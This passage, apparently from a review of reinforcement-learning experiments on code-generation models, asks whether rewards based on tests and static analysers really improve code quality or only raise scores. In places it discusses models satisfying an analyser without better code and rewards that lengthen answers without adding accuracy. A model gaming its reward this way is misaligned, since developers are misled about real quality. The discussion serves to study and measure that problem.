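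Combining the analyser with tests prevents empty programs, but the gains can still be superficial. Kadam trained two Gemma models, of about 31 and 25 billion parameters, on a reward that combined the two. With four attempts per problem and the same method of choosing among them, the trained models had about a third fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than the untrained ones (12.9 compared with 19.2 for the larger model, and 14.0 compared with 20.7 for the smaller). But changes in the complexity of their code were within the margin of error, as was the 0.07-point improvement in human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

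This is a reason to be cautious about the very large gains that Yao and colleagues report, because they scored their models with the same analysers they used in the reward. Robeyns and Aitchison's result is more convincing because people also preferred the code. The two sets of human ratings may differ because Robeyns and Aitchison's problems contained obvious flaws to remove, while the Gemma models were larger and may have written fairly clean code from the start. An analyser that is easy to satisfy without improving the code could also miss a decline that people would notice, so a steady score in a test-only run is weak evidence that quality has not declined.

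Other recent experiments lack a measurement needed to judge the drift thesis. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, trained a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters with a weight of 0.7 on tests and 0.1 each on correct syntax, an analyser's findings and similarity in how data moves through the program. Its pass rate on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. They suggest that the reward encourages well-structured programs, but they report only pass rates for these tasks and did not train a model on tests alone for comparison. They also used a KL coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times that of the other two experiments, so it would have been useful to know whether the model's style changed less.

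*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tracks the length of the model's answers under different rewards. Some combinations of rewards made answers much longer without making them more accurate. Rewards that developers add to the tests can therefore cause wordiness, and removing the test-only reward wouldn't necessarily fix it.

All the test-only runs with published code quality scores used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models' behavior is hard to predict. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the 7B model's type annotations and its security on the broader set of tasks changed less than the 0.5B model's, but its database queries became just as insecure. Larger models' initial habits may be harder to change, but commercial training runs can also last much longer and use tasks with dozens of steps.

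No published training run seems to have tracked complexity, duplication or exception handling under a test-only reward yet. One useful comparison wouldn't require new training, because Together AI's DeepSWE and its starting model, Qwen3-32B, are both public. Researchers could have both models write patches for the same issues, keep the issues that both solve, and ask maintainers to compare the patches without knowing which model wrote them.
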